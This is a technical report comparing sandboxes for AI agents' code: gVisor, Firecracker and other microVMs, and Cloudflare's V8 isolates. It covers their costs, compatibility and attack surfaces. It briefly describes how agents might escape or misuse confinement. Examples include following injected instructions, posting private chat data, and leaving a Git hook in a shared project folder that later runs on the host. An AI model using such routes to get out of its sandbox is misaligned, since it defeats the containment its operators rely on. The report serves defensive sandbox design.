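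gVisor lists what the Sentry may do on the host. It can talk to the Gofer and use the file descriptors it receives, and it can send and receive raw packets through a virtual network device. Otherwise it has a small set of calls for tasks such as synchronization, timers, signals and closing files. It cannot create new network sockets unless the operator chooses to use the host's network stack. A seccomp filter enforces the list, and unlike a filter for an ordinary container, it doesn't need to fit whatever the agent might run. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, counted 211 Linux system calls that gVisor offered to programs at the time, and 55 that the Sentry used on the host. *a tour of the gvisor front*, an undated personal blog post about a more recent version, gives about 68 host calls.

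An attacker who exploits a bug in the Sentry gains control of an ordinary process that has very limited privileges and can make only these few system calls. To take over the machine, the attacker would normally need a second bug, in the part of the host's kernel that those calls can reach. The Sentry and Linux share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C programs such as the Linux kernel.

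gVisor would very likely have prevented DeepSeek's first crash. A recursive search in a gVisor sandbox enters the Sentry's version of `/proc`, so it would not have run the faulty kernel code. If a program in the sandbox reads the kernel's log, it gets lines that the Sentry has made up, such as "Committing treasure map to memory".

### What gVisor costs while programs run

The slowdown depends mostly on how often a program makes system calls. gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains that ordinary instructions run directly on the processor, so a program that only calculates doesn't slow down. A program that constantly exchanges small messages or opens small files does, because gVisor intercepts each system call.

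*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports on nine agents running under gVisor at a healthcare technology company. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, which is trivial compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to reply. Reading files sequentially was about 20 to 40% slower, but these agents rarely had to wait for files. A coding agent that compiles a large project is more likely to be slowed noticeably.

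*a tour of the gvisor front* compared Systrap with runc on heavier loads. With Systrap, computing a checksum of a 256 MB file took 1.4 times as long, and the web server nginx was 5.8 times slower under a stress test. A test sending tiny requests to the Redis database was 12.4 times slower, and most of that slowdown remained when the sandbox used the host's network code instead of gVisor's. These are one person's measurements, but they follow the pattern the Performance Guide describes.

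The results look much better for ordinary services. In a post published by gVisor (2021), engineers at the Chinese payments company Ant reported an overhead below 1% for 70% of their applications and below 3% for another 25%. They had done a lot of work to remove bottlenecks for their own software. A stress test also makes system calls constantly, which few real services do.

*SysComb* (2026) measured several ways to intercept a system call on Linux, though not gVisor's. Methods that pass each call to a monitor outside the kernel took about 2.7 to 12 microseconds per call, while filters inside the kernel took less than half a microsecond. If gVisor also added 2.7 to 12 microseconds per call, a build with a million system calls would take about 3 to 12 seconds longer, which is minor in a twenty-minute coding session. A 50-millisecond snippet that makes 2,000 calls while loading its libraries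 would take 5 to 24 milliseconds longer.

Many published gVisor performance figures are too old to rely on. In August 2026, a user named Junior asked on gVisor's mailing list why he couldn't reproduce the Performance Guide's disk results (Junior, 2026, *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*). The gVisor developer Zach Koopmans replied that the guide was about six years old and predated Systrap. Junior's own test had gVisor running five to six times faster than runc, and Koopmans said something must be wrong with the test.

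Young and colleagues' 2019 study found some of the largest slowdowns reported for gVisor. Simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and large downloads took 2.8 times as long. Opening and closing a file on the host took 216 times as long, at 518 microseconds instead of 2.4. These tests predate Systrap and directfs, so they are a poor guide to gVisor's present speed.

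The study still shows where the time went. Opening a file in the sandbox's own memory was only 12 times slower than in an ordinary container, so most of the 518 microseconds came from going through the Gofer. Importing a Python library usually took two to four times as long when its files were on the host. When they were in the sandbox's memory, the import was sometimes faster than in an ordinary container, so an operator can save time on short snippets by storing common libraries there.

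### Programs that behave differently

gVisor passes no system call through to the host kernel, so it lacks any Linux feature that its developers haven't rebuilt. Wang and Zheng warn that this can cause problems for build tools that depend on subtle details of the kernel, and coding agents run many build tools.

The largest test of this comes from engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 software-engineering test cases under both runc and gVisor. At first 86.8% passed under runc and 85.2% under gVisor. Many of the extra failures came from a few projects, and a single fix sometimes repaired hundreds of cases. After the fixes, gVisor's pass rate was 86.9%. Here are five of the ten test sets, with gVisor's results after the fixes:

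| Test set | Cases | Passed with runc | Passed with gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 26.81% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 73.16% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 97.75% |
| All ten sets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 86.91% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to gVisor barely reduces correctness. That seems fair for typical software projects, but the totals are less precise than they look. gVisor can hardly reproduce Linux's behavior better than Linux does, so its three-point lead on Multi-SWE-bench must come largely from tests that pass or fail by chance. Random differences of that size could hide some real failures elsewhere. Two of the 89 terminal tasks failed only under gVisor.

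Even small differences between gVisor and Linux can matter. In the terminal program tmux, which many agents use to keep a shell open, one bug made gVisor use 96.6% of a processor core while tmux was idle. When a program checks which of its open connections are ready, Linux writes the result in one field and leaves the program's request unchanged. gVisor overwrote the request as well, so tmux kept checking a connection that it had already closed. No test would have failed, and the team found the bug only because processor use across the cluster was strangely high.

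Other programs failed because gVisor did not implement a system call for copying data between files, or lacked a file in `/proc` that they needed. The project has since accepted more than ten of Tencent's fixes.

Some failures seen under gVisor came from bugs in the project being built. An Android project often failed under gVisor because one part of its build deleted a folder while another was still writing to it. gVisor's slower system calls make such collisions more likely, but the same build also failed in five of seven runs under runc. Tan and colleagues recommend running the same command under runc before attributing a failure to gVisor.

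gVisor's compatibility with Linux software is still improving. In September 2026 gVisor announced support for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, and showed a full graphical desktop running in a sandbox. But gVisor's *Applications* page states that there "always will be" unimplemented features and bugs. According to *a tour of the gvisor front*, tools that read the processor's performance counters or load small monitoring programs into the kernel don't work. An agent that has to diagnose a slow server may need these tools. Some surrounding software also needs changes. For example, Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents, has to route connections to a gVisor sandbox through a separate proxy because the usual direct method doesn't work.

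### Compared with a virtual machine

gVisor and virtual machines both put a second kernel between the program and the host, and gVisor has no emulated devices for an attacker to exploit. Supporters sometimes describe gVisor as equal in strength to a virtual machine. The gVisor project avoids a simple ranking and says that a virtual machine's security depends largely on which parts of the host it exposes.

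*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor below Kata Containers, which runs containers in lightweight virtual machines, because the host's operating system handles some of gVisor's system calls. This is a weak reason by itself, since the software that runs a virtual machine also makes system calls to the host.

A better reason is that under Systrap the agent's program remains a process of the host's kernel. That kernel schedules the program, receives its hardware faults first, and runs the filter that diverts its system calls. The program can reach a flaw in any of this code, even though the Sentry handles the calls. In a virtual machine, the guest's kernel handles most of these tasks. Virtual machines don't remove the risk entirely. gVisor's documentation mentions a processor-related flaw that a program could exploit without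 needing a particular system call, and the Xen hypervisor was also vulnerable to it.

gVisor sandboxes also share more with one another than virtual machines usually do. They compete for the same kernel locks, as *Locked In, Leaked Out* found. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) adds that sandboxes started from the same image may read the same copy of its files in the host's memory, which can leak information through timing.

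*Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that gives every agent job its own sandbox, uses Firecracker because its designers consider a hardware boundary with few devices the strongest that still starts fast enough. Google, by contrast, uses gVisor in Cloud Run, a service that runs code from the general public, so it evidently considers gVisor strong enough for at least some hostile tenants. For agents that make mistakes or follow injected instructions, gVisor removes most of the danger of a shared kernel. The claim that it protects as well as a virtual machine against a skilled attacker with time to prepare rests mainly on its design, and there is good reason to doubt it because gVisor still depends on the host kernel.

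The choice between gVisor and microVMs often depends on practical limits. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary cloud virtual machines, whereas they considered microVMs to need physical servers, which cost more. Some clouds do allow one virtual machine to run inside another, but this is usually slower. Running gVisor inside a virtual machine also provides two boundaries: each agent has its own Sentry, and an attacker who gets past it and takes over the virtual machine's kernel must still get through the hypervisor to reach the physical machine.

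## Virtual machines and microVMs

An agent at DeepSeek ran a command that crashed a shared kernel, stopping every container on it. If each agent has its own virtual machine, the same command stops only that agent's work. Even if the agent's code takes complete control of its kernel, the processor still confines that kernel and the programs running on it.

### How the processor confines a kernel

If a guest's kernel ran at the machine's highest privilege level, the guest would control the host. Intel and AMD processors therefore have a separate guest mode, with its own privilege levels for the kernel and for ordinary programs. Arm processors have an equivalent. A kernel in guest mode runs nearly all of its instructions at full speed, but a few return control to the host.

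On Linux, KVM and a virtual machine monitor share the hypervisor's work. KVM, part of the host's kernel, switches the processor in and out of guest mode. The virtual machine monitor, such as QEMU or Firecracker, is an ordinary process that sets up the guest and emulates its devices.

To start a guest, the monitor sets aside part of its own memory, copies a kernel into it and has KVM create a virtual processor. KVM loads the guest's registers and executes an instruction that puts the real processor in guest mode. When a program in the guest makes a system call, the processor jumps to the guest's kernel without leaving guest mode.

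The processor leaves guest mode when the guest does something the host must handle, such as writing to a device, or when the host's timer goes off. This switch is called an exit. The processor saves the guest's registers, records the reason for the exit and jumps to a fixed point in KVM. KVM handles many exits itself and passes others, mostly those involving devices, to the monitor. The guest then continues from where it stopped.

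Memory addresses need a second translation. The guest's kernel keeps its own page tables, but the "physical" addresses in them are only positions in the memory that the monitor set aside. The processor looks these up in a second table, which KVM controls and the guest cannot reach. If *G* is the guest's table and *H* is the host's, a program's address *v* leads to the real location *H*(*G*(*v*)). The guest's kernel can write any entry in *G*, but it can only reach locations that *H* contains.

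This makes some memory accesses slower. Translation tables commonly have four levels, so an ordinary lookup takes four reads. In a virtual machine, the processor needs four reads to find each of the guest's four tables and one more to read it, or 20 in all. Translating the final address takes another four, bringing the total to 24. The processor caches recent translations, so most accesses avoid the full lookup. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for agents, puts the overall slowdown under Firecracker at roughly 2 to 8% compared with running directly on the machine.

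### One disk write, from the guest to the host

Suppose a test script in a Firecracker microVM adds a line to `/work/results.txt`. The script makes a system call, and the guest kernel copies the line into its own memory and returns. Nothing has reached the host yet. The script then makes another system call to save the file to disk.

The guest's kernel works out where on its disk the line belongs, say at sector 2,048. The disk is a virtio device. Virtio is a standard for devices that exist only in software, so it doesn't imitate the many registers of a real disk controller. The guest's driver queues a request in the guest's memory with the operation, the sector number and the location of the data, then writes to a special address to announce it. The host's table has no memory at that address, so the processor exits to KVM, which wakes the monitor.

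The monitor reads the request and checks that the data lies within the guest's memory and that the sector lies within its disk. The disk is a file on the host, divided into 512-byte sectors, so sector 2,048 begins 1,048,576 bytes into the file. The monitor makes an ordinary system call to write at that position, and the host's kernel passes the data to the real disk. The monitor then marks the request as finished and has KVM send the guest an interrupt, and the script continues.

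The host handles only numbered blocks and never receives the path `/work/results.txt`, whereas in gVisor the Gofer or the Sentry opens the host's file by name. A program in the microVM can choose the sector and the data, but not which host file the monitor writes to. However, a hostile guest controls the queue and can fill it with false lengths and addresses. A mistake in the monitor's checks could then let the guest read or overwrite the monitor's memory.

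A guest can also slow its neighbors by writing constantly. Firecracker lets operators limit the bandwidth and operations per second of each virtual disk and network card.

### Removing most of the computer

QEMU, a widely used conventional monitor, can imitate a whole PC, including startup firmware, graphics, USB ports and several generations of disk controllers and network cards. This lets it run almost any operating system, but every imitated device adds code that a hostile guest might exploit.

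Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Firecracker for Lambda, its service for running short pieces of customers' code. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that Lambda first used traditional virtual machines, which could not start or scale fast enough for the features customers wanted. According to Browserbase, the engineers started from crosvm, Google's virtual machine monitor, and removed more than half of its code. Firecracker is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

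Firecracker's website lists only five emulated devices: a disk, a network card, a socket for exchanging data with the host, a text console, and a keyboard controller used only to stop the machine. Firecracker has no startup firmware, so it loads a Linux kernel directly into memory and starts it. When AWS introduced it, Firecracker supported only fairly recent Linux kernels built with particular options. It also had no graphics or accelerators, and could not give a guest direct control of a physical device.

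Firecracker also limits what an attacker gains by taking over the monitor. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process. In production, a small launcher called the jailer confines that process using control groups, namespaces and a nearly empty root folder, and gives up its own administrator rights before Firecracker starts. A seccomp filter then blocks the system calls that Firecracker doesn't need. The same tools confine ordinary containers, but Firecracker's filter can be much tighter, like the one for gVisor's Sentry.

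Operators don't always use all of this protection. The first version of *Tracekit Box* runs Firecracker without the jailer, so a guest that took over the monitor would be limited by the seccomp filter but not by the jailer.

### The figures from 2020

*Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) reported that a microVM booted in about 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MB of memory. The Firecracker project's website still gives these figures, and adds that one host can create up to 150 microVMs per second. These figures cover only part of the overhead of a microVM sandbox, though people often quote them as the total.

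The 5 MB is the monitor's own memory, which Browserbase describes as the bookkeeping the host must hold before the guest allocates anything. It excludes the guest's kernel, the programs the agent runs, and the file data that kernel caches. For example, 1,000 guests using 512 MB each take up 512 GB, and Firecracker adds at most 5 GB, or about 1%. The number of agents that fit on a machine therefore depends mainly on the guests' own memory use.

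The boot time covers only the period until the guest's first program starts, and it applies to a minimal Linux system. An agent usually needs much more. Adwankar's *The box an agent runs in* examines, from the inside, the hosted machine that runs Claude Code for people who use it from a phone. The kernel's name identifies the machine as a Firecracker guest. Its first program started after about 430 milliseconds, but the harness, a 324 MB program, took about 6.4 seconds to appear.

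This is one developer's observation of one service, but it shows how much startup work can remain after the kernel has booted. The 6.4 seconds add about half a percent to a twenty-minute coding session. For a snippet that runs for 50 milliseconds, even the 125 milliseconds from 2020 would be two and a half times the running time. Operators can avoid much of this delay by resuming a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already started.

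In June 2026 AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs, which rents out Firecracker microVMs as sandboxes, one for each user or session. A sandbox can keep its memory and disk for up to eight hours, and AWS suspends it when the user is away. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup where Anthropic hosts the harness and the microVM runs only the tool calls. In the service Adwankar examined, the harness is inside the microVM, on a read-only disk.

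### Firecracker, Kata Containers and QEMU

Firecracker boots from a kernel file and disk files, but most operators already have container images and tools such as Kubernetes. Kata Containers lets them use those images and tools to run containers inside virtual machines. It replaces runc, as gVisor's runsc does, but it starts a virtual machine with a small Linux kernel, and a helper program inside the guest then starts the container. Kata can run the virtual machine with QEMU, Firecracker or another monitor, so its features depend partly on that choice.

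Kata also has its own monitor, Dragonball. In *A Sandbox Service Built on Kata and PVM*, Wang (2026) describes a demonstration for agents in which Dragonball ran in the same process as the rest of Kata's host software. This saves memory and leaves fewer processes to manage.

QEMU, Firecracker and Kata differ most clearly in their access to a graphics processor (GPU). A host usually gives a guest a GPU by passing the physical device through, which lets the guest's driver control it directly. The GPU can read and write memory by itself, so the host needs another hardware table to confine it to the guest's memory. The host also normally has to keep all of that memory in place, which makes it hard to overcommit. QEMU supports passthrough, Firecracker does not, and Kata can offer it with a suitable monitor, though support varies by product and cloud. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, part of the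 documentation for a product based on Kata, lists support for Nvidia's H100 GPU as a preview feature on physical servers and Azure, with no support on AWS or Google Cloud.

| | Firecracker | Kata Containers | QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated devices | Five | Depends on the monitor | Up to a complete PC |
| GPU passthrough | No | With some monitors | Yes |
| Guest system | Linux | Linux, started from container images | Linux, Windows and many others |
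| Host system | Linux with KVM | Linux | Linux, macOS, Windows and others |

Most agents don't need a GPU in the sandbox, because the model runs on a provider's servers. An agent that trains or tests models of its own may need one, and an agent that has to build and test Windows software needs a Windows guest. Either job may require QEMU, despite its larger attack surface.

Large operators already use Kata for code they don't trust. The Stack reports that Microsoft's Azure uses it to isolate containers and that IBM runs customers' code in it. Google, which built gVisor, now offers a microVM option alongside it in GKE Sandbox, according to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*.

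### Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel

Firecracker needs Linux and KVM, but many coding agents run on Macs and Windows laptops. In April 2026, Docker launched a product for these machines that gives each agent session a microVM. Docker looked at existing monitors and then wrote its own, which uses the hypervisor built into each operating system (Docker, *Why MicroVMs*, 2026).

Docker stopped using ordinary containers for its sandboxes mainly because it was difficult to run Docker safely inside one. Each sandbox now runs a private Docker service inside a virtual machine, an approach similar to DeepSeek's.

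A Docker post claims that the company's sandboxes start so fast that developers face no tradeoff, but it gives no measurements. Another post on Docker's website says they start "in seconds" and warns readers not to apply Firecracker's figures of 125 milliseconds and 5 MB to Docker's monitor. In September 2026, InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reported that Docker had begun hosting the same kind of sandbox on its own servers, with the same commands.

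SideKernel, the sandbox for Macs that Prasakis presented in October 2026, is based on the view that developers skip sandboxes because they are awkward to use. Prasakis first surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 (38%) currently used a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one, including 21 who had never considered it.

The true share of developers who use sandboxes is uncertain. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects sandboxes to be less common elsewhere. But the survey may have missed people who have a sandbox without thinking of it as one. Seven of the 35 who said they had never used an isolation environment also said the sandbox built into their coding agent was sufficient. Codex, which 26 respondents used, turns its sandbox on by default.

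Eight of the 33 current and former users complained about having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it slow or difficult to share files with the host. Trouble with network connections was also a common complaint. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed their machine down. Docker may therefore be wrong to treat startup speed as the main reason developers avoid sandboxes.

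SideKernel addresses these complaints by making the virtual machine feel like the developer's own computer. The command `sidekernel` starts a microVM and shares the current folder with it. The developer can drag in other files, paste screenshots and, without extra configuration, open a web server that the agent has started. Claude Code is already logged in and has the user's plugins, and a `save` command keeps newly installed packages for the next session.

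Prasakis then wrote 23 tests based on the complaints and applied them to five microVM sandboxes that run on a Mac. Each test checks for a built-in feature, such as the ability to open a network port while the sandbox is running.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
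| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The scores count features, and a feature passes even if it is tedious to use. Prasakis built one of the products and chose the tests, which he acknowledges as a source of bias. None of the tests tried to break out of a sandbox, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review. The results can therefore help someone choose a sandbox for convenience, but they are not evidence that any of the five is harder to escape than another.

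A Linux microVM also can't do everything that a process sandbox on a Mac can. Prasakis notes that it is unsuitable for testing native Mac applications and lacks some Mac commands.

### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

Most cloud customers who want to run microVMs have to choose between renting physical servers and running one virtual machine inside another, a choice that put Tencent's engineers off microVMs. Running one virtual machine inside another, called nested virtualization, is slower because the outer hypervisor takes part in many of the inner guest's exits.

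AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on November 9, 2026 to remove this choice. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* that each sandbox gets a virtual machine that takes its processor time and memory from the customer's rented machine but runs beside it rather than inside it. AWS's Nitro hypervisor separates the two directly. AWS claims that computing and memory access are almost as fast as without the sandbox, and it charges only the usual price of the rented machine.

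On Amazon's Kubernetes service, a customer turns on a Nitro sandbox by adding one line to a container's configuration. *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) describes two modes. In isolated mode, the sandbox protects the rented machine and its other containers from the agent's code. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the people who administer the machine. The hypervisor produces a cryptographic proof of which code is running, and AWS's key service can withhold decryption keys until it has checked that proof.

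According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), Nitro Sandboxes are limited to five per virtual processor, don't support GPU passthrough, and have half the computing power on machines whose processor cores each run two threads. A machine with 192 virtual processors could therefore hold at most 960 sandboxes, while DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one machine. Nitro Sandboxes seem better suited to coding sessions that need a good share of a processor than to thousands of agents that mostly wait for a model to reply.

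Nitro also moves device code off the main processor. Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, told Vaughan-Nichols's publisher that the hypervisor on the main processor does little more than divide up processor time and memory. The software for virtual disks and networks runs on separate computers inside the same enclosure. A guest that exploited a bug in that software would not immediately control the processor that runs other customers' code.

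### What a hostile guest can still reach

A program in a container can make hundreds of different system calls to the host's kernel. In a microVM, even a program that has taken over the guest kernel can reach only the code that handles VM exits, the monitor's few devices, and the host system calls the monitor makes for it. *Firecracker* (2021), a summary of the design paper, notes that the monitor can be simple because it leaves most tasks to Linux. The host's disk and network code therefore still handles data from the guest.

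The consequences of a bug depend on where it is. An attacker who exploits the monitor's disk code controls only one confined process and needs a second bug to take over the host. KVM is part of the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits it may take over the whole host without a second bug, and the jailer can't prevent this.

iximiuz Labs turned off nested virtualization after a series of serious flaws in KVM and the Linux kernel, so its course on confining microVMs, *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer*, is currently unavailable. Nested virtualization is a particularly complicated part of KVM because KVM has to imitate the processor's virtualization features for the guest. An operator who doesn't need it can turn it off so that guests can't reach that code.

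Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* calls the microVM the only isolation method that really isolates. However, Unikraft sells microVM technology, and its own diagrams place the hypervisor and the hardware, which every guest depends on, outside the protected area. Guests also share parts of the processor, so one may be able to learn about another by measuring how long operations take.

Features that make a microVM convenient can widen the attack surface again. SideKernel shares the developer's folder through VirtioFS, so the guest can send the host requests about named files and folders, which are more varied than reads and writes of numbered blocks. A shared folder also gives an agent a way around the hypervisor. If the agent can write to the project's `.git` folder, it can leave a Git hook that later runs on the host. Docker's sandboxes also share the project folder by default,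 although Docker says they have "no path back to the host".

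## V8 isolates

An isolate is a compartment within V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It has no kernel, disk or process of its own, and a single process can hold thousands of isolates. A virtual machine gives every agent a whole operating system, even for a task as small as adding up a column of numbers.

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of servers that sit in front of other people's websites. Its Workers service, which runs customers' code on those servers, has used isolates since it launched about eight years ago. Varda explained the choice in a 2019 talk, *Fine-Grained Sandboxing with V8 Isolates*. Cloudflare had 10 million customers and wanted to run their code in every location, but some locations had only about a dozen machines. Web browsers had already solved a similar problem, because they have to start code from many strangers quickly and keep each stranger's code separate from the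 rest.

### What the tenants share

V8 is a library that other programs can build on, and an isolate is one JavaScript environment running inside such a program. Each isolate has its own global variables and its own heap, the memory that holds its objects.

All the isolates in a process share a page table, so V8 itself has to keep their data apart. It relies first on the fact that JavaScript has no way to name a memory address. A script can use only the objects it has created or received, and whatever those refer to. If it tries to read item 5,000 of a ten-item list, V8 checks the number against the list's length and returns "undefined". Unless V8 has a bug, a script has no way to refer to another tenant's data.

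The tenants can share almost everything else. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and each container has its own libraries and usually its own language runtime. An isolate adds only the customer's code, which Varda wanted to keep to about a megabyte. The process holds one copy each of V8's compiler, its garbage collector (which frees memory a program no longer needs) and the software that handles web requests. According to Cloudflare's *How Workers works*, one instance of the runtime can hold hundreds or thousands of isolates and has to start a JavaScript engine only once.

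Isolates also reduce the processor time needed to switch between tenants. Many Workers need less than a millisecond for each request, so one processor core may switch tenants thousands of times a second. If each tenant had its own process, the kernel would have to change page tables at every switch, and messages between the tenant's code and the server software would cross a process boundary. Cloudflare's *Security model* estimates that giving every tenant a process could easily use ten times as much processor time.

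A Worker keeps nothing important in memory between requests, so the runtime can remove an idle isolate whenever it needs the space. Varda described a server that limits its isolates to a total of 8 GB of memory. When they reach that limit, the runtime removes the one that has gone unused the longest.

Sharing a process makes it harder to deal with a script that uses too much memory or processor time. Linux can kill one container's process and leave the others running, but V8's built-in memory limit aborts the whole process and every tenant in it. Cloudflare therefore checks an isolate's memory use each time the script hands back control. If the isolate is slightly over its limit, it finishes its current requests and a new isolate takes the next ones. If it is far over, the runtime kills it. The limit is now 128 MB, including WebAssembly memory, according to Cloudflare's documentation. To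 stop endless loops, the runtime sets a kernel timer that goes off after a certain amount of processor time, and V8 then stops the script with an exception that the script cannot catch.

### One snippet in a Dynamic Worker

An ordinary Worker runs code that a developer uploaded in advance, which doesn't suit a model that writes a new program every few seconds. In March 2026, Cloudflare opened Dynamic Workers to all paying Workers customers. This feature lets one Worker start another from code supplied as text. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, by Varda, Pai and Gupta, shows how an agent can use the feature to search a chat room.

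A user asks the agent to summarize what Alice has said lately. The harness, which is itself a Worker, has given the model a short description of an object named `CHAT_ROOM`. The description is written in TypeScript (JavaScript with declared types) and lists functions for fetching recent messages, subscribing to new ones, and posting a message. The model writes a few lines of JavaScript that fetch the last 1,000 messages and keep those whose author is Alice.

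The harness passes this code to the Worker Loader, the interface that creates Dynamic Workers, with a few settings. The `env` setting contains the objects the code may use, here only `CHAT_ROOM`. The `globalOutbound` setting controls the code's network access, and the harness sets it to `null` to block all direct connections. The runtime then creates an isolate, usually on the same machine as the harness and even in the same thread, and V8 compiles the code.

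Inside the isolate, `CHAT_ROOM` is a stub with no access to the chat database. When the code calls `getHistory(1000)`, the runtime sends the request to the harness, which runs the real function and returns the messages. The code filters them inside the isolate and returns only Alice's messages. The harness gives those to the model and never uses the isolate again.

Varda and colleagues report that a new isolate starts within a few milliseconds and needs only a few megabytes of memory. Startup adds about 10% to the running time of a 50-millisecond snippet, roughly the same as Sandlock. The arrangement also saves tokens because messages from everyone else never enter the model's prompt. Varda and colleagues report that converting a set of MCP tools into a TypeScript interface can cut token use by 81%.

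An injected instruction might cause the model to write hostile code. That code couldn't send the chat history to an outside server, because `fetch()`, JavaScript's usual function for web requests, throws an exception. But it could post private information in the chat room by calling the function that posts messages. If the agent only summarizes messages, the developer can prevent this by leaving that function out of the interface.

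The developer also has to restrict network access explicitly. According to Cloudflare's *API reference*, a Dynamic Worker without a `globalOutbound` setting inherits the network access of the Worker that created it, which usually means the whole public internet. This default is risky for unreviewed code.

The loader's `load()` method creates a new Worker each time, while `get()` takes an identifier and may reuse an isolate already in memory. Reuse makes sense for a generated application that many people visit. For example, Varda and colleagues describe Zite, a company whose users build business applications by chatting with a model. Each automation runs in its own Dynamic Worker, and Zite handles millions of executions a day. `load()` is safer for one-off snippets because no variables can remain from an earlier task.

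Varda and colleagues say there is no limit on how many Dynamic Workers can run at once across the service, but there is a limit per request. Cloudflare's *Limits* allows a single request to a Worker to have four different Dynamic Workers active at a time, while a Durable Object, which is a Worker with its own lasting storage, can have ten. To run 50 snippets in parallel, an agent therefore has to spread them over several requests. The harness can also limit each Dynamic Worker's processor time and the number of further requests it makes, according to Cloudflare's *Custom limits*. Cloudflare's library for running model-written code stops each execution after 30 seconds by default, according to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers*.

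### What an isolate cannot run

Most of what a coding agent does involves starting other programs. An isolate can't do this because the process around it gives the tenant a JavaScript engine but no operating system. The documentation for workerd, the open-source version of the Workers runtime, hosted on Mintlify, describes the Node.js module for starting other programs as a stub that does nothing useful. A script that tries to run `ls` gets an error or no result.

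| What the agent wants to run | In a Dynamic Worker |
|---|---|
| JavaScript that reshapes a reply from a web service | Yes |
| TypeScript | Yes, after conversion to JavaScript |
| A package written in plain JavaScript | Often, if the harness bundles it with the code first |
| Python | Yes, but it starts much more slowly |
| A shell command, `git` or `npm install` | No |
| A package that includes compiled C++ | No |
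| A database server or a Linux test suite | No |

Bundling a package means fetching it and its dependencies, then combining the files before the isolate starts. Cloudflare provides a library that does this inside a Worker. Another library gives the code a substitute for a disk, with functions to read, search and edit files in Cloudflare's storage. An agent could use it to correct a spelling mistake in 40 files, but couldn't then compile the project to see whether the change broke anything.

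Cloudflare strongly recommends JavaScript over Python for one-off snippets, arguing that a model can write either equally well. This argument is reasonable for reshaping data or calling a web service, but less convincing for statistics or scientific work, where much of Python's value is in libraries that contain compiled code.

WebAssembly can bring some of this software into an isolate. It is a compact binary format for programs that compilers can produce from languages such as C, Rust and Go, and V8 translates it into the processor's own instructions. A WebAssembly program normally works within its own block of memory, using positions in the block instead of real addresses, and it can call only the outside functions that its host program provides. It can also run in engines unrelated to V8. A developer has to recompile existing software to WebAssembly, and a program that starts other processes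 will still fail because the host doesn't provide that function. Varda noted in 2019 that a program written in Go had to include Go's own garbage collector and standard libraries, which added to its size and undid much of the saving from sharing an engine.

Isolates therefore suit code snippets but are no use for a typical coding session, for which Cloudflare sells containers. An agent can use both, handling data in isolates and running builds in a container.

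### Why a V8 bug is worse on a shared server

V8 has to translate hostile programs into fast machine code while they run, and small mistakes can be serious. Varda's talk gives the real example of `Math.expm1`, which calculates *e*ˣ − 1. V8's optimizer assumed that the result was always either an ordinary number or "not a number", but the function can also return negative zero, which V8 treats as a separate case. Attackers could use that oversight to mislead the optimizer about a value's type and then break out of V8.

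In 2024, the V8 team used an invented function, which replaces certain numbers in a list with words, to explain how such bugs corrupt memory. The function checks that position 100 is inside the list, then converts the item there to a number. But the attacker has put an object at that position whose own conversion code shrinks the list to a single item. The function then writes to position 100, which is now outside the list, and overwrites whatever V8 has stored there.

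Rewriting V8 in Rust would prevent this mistake in hand-written functions, but a compiler written in Rust could still make the same wrong assumption and produce faulty machine code. Removing the compilers wouldn't be enough either, because roughly half of the exploited V8 bugs were in other parts of the engine. The team estimates that removing the compilers and rewriting the other parts would make heavy calculations run 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse.

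Between 2021 and 2023, every Chrome exploit that researchers caught in real attacks began with memory corruption in a renderer, the process that displays a web page. In 60% of them, the vulnerability was in V8. Varda and colleagues at Cloudflare acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical virtual machine hypervisors.

In Chrome, a bug like this gives the attacker much less than it would on a shared server, because Chrome puts each site in its own process and uses the operating system to restrict what that process can do. Chromium's security guidance describes such an attack, when it succeeds, as running code "inside the renderer sandbox". The attacker controls a process that mostly holds data from the attacker's own site, and needs another bug to reach the user's files or other sites.

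A Workers process can hold the code and passwords of thousands of customers, along with the requests their code is handling. An attacker who can read anywhere in that process's memory may not need a second bug, because the valuable data is already there. Anyone can open an account and upload a script, so the attacker doesn't have to trick someone into visiting a web page.

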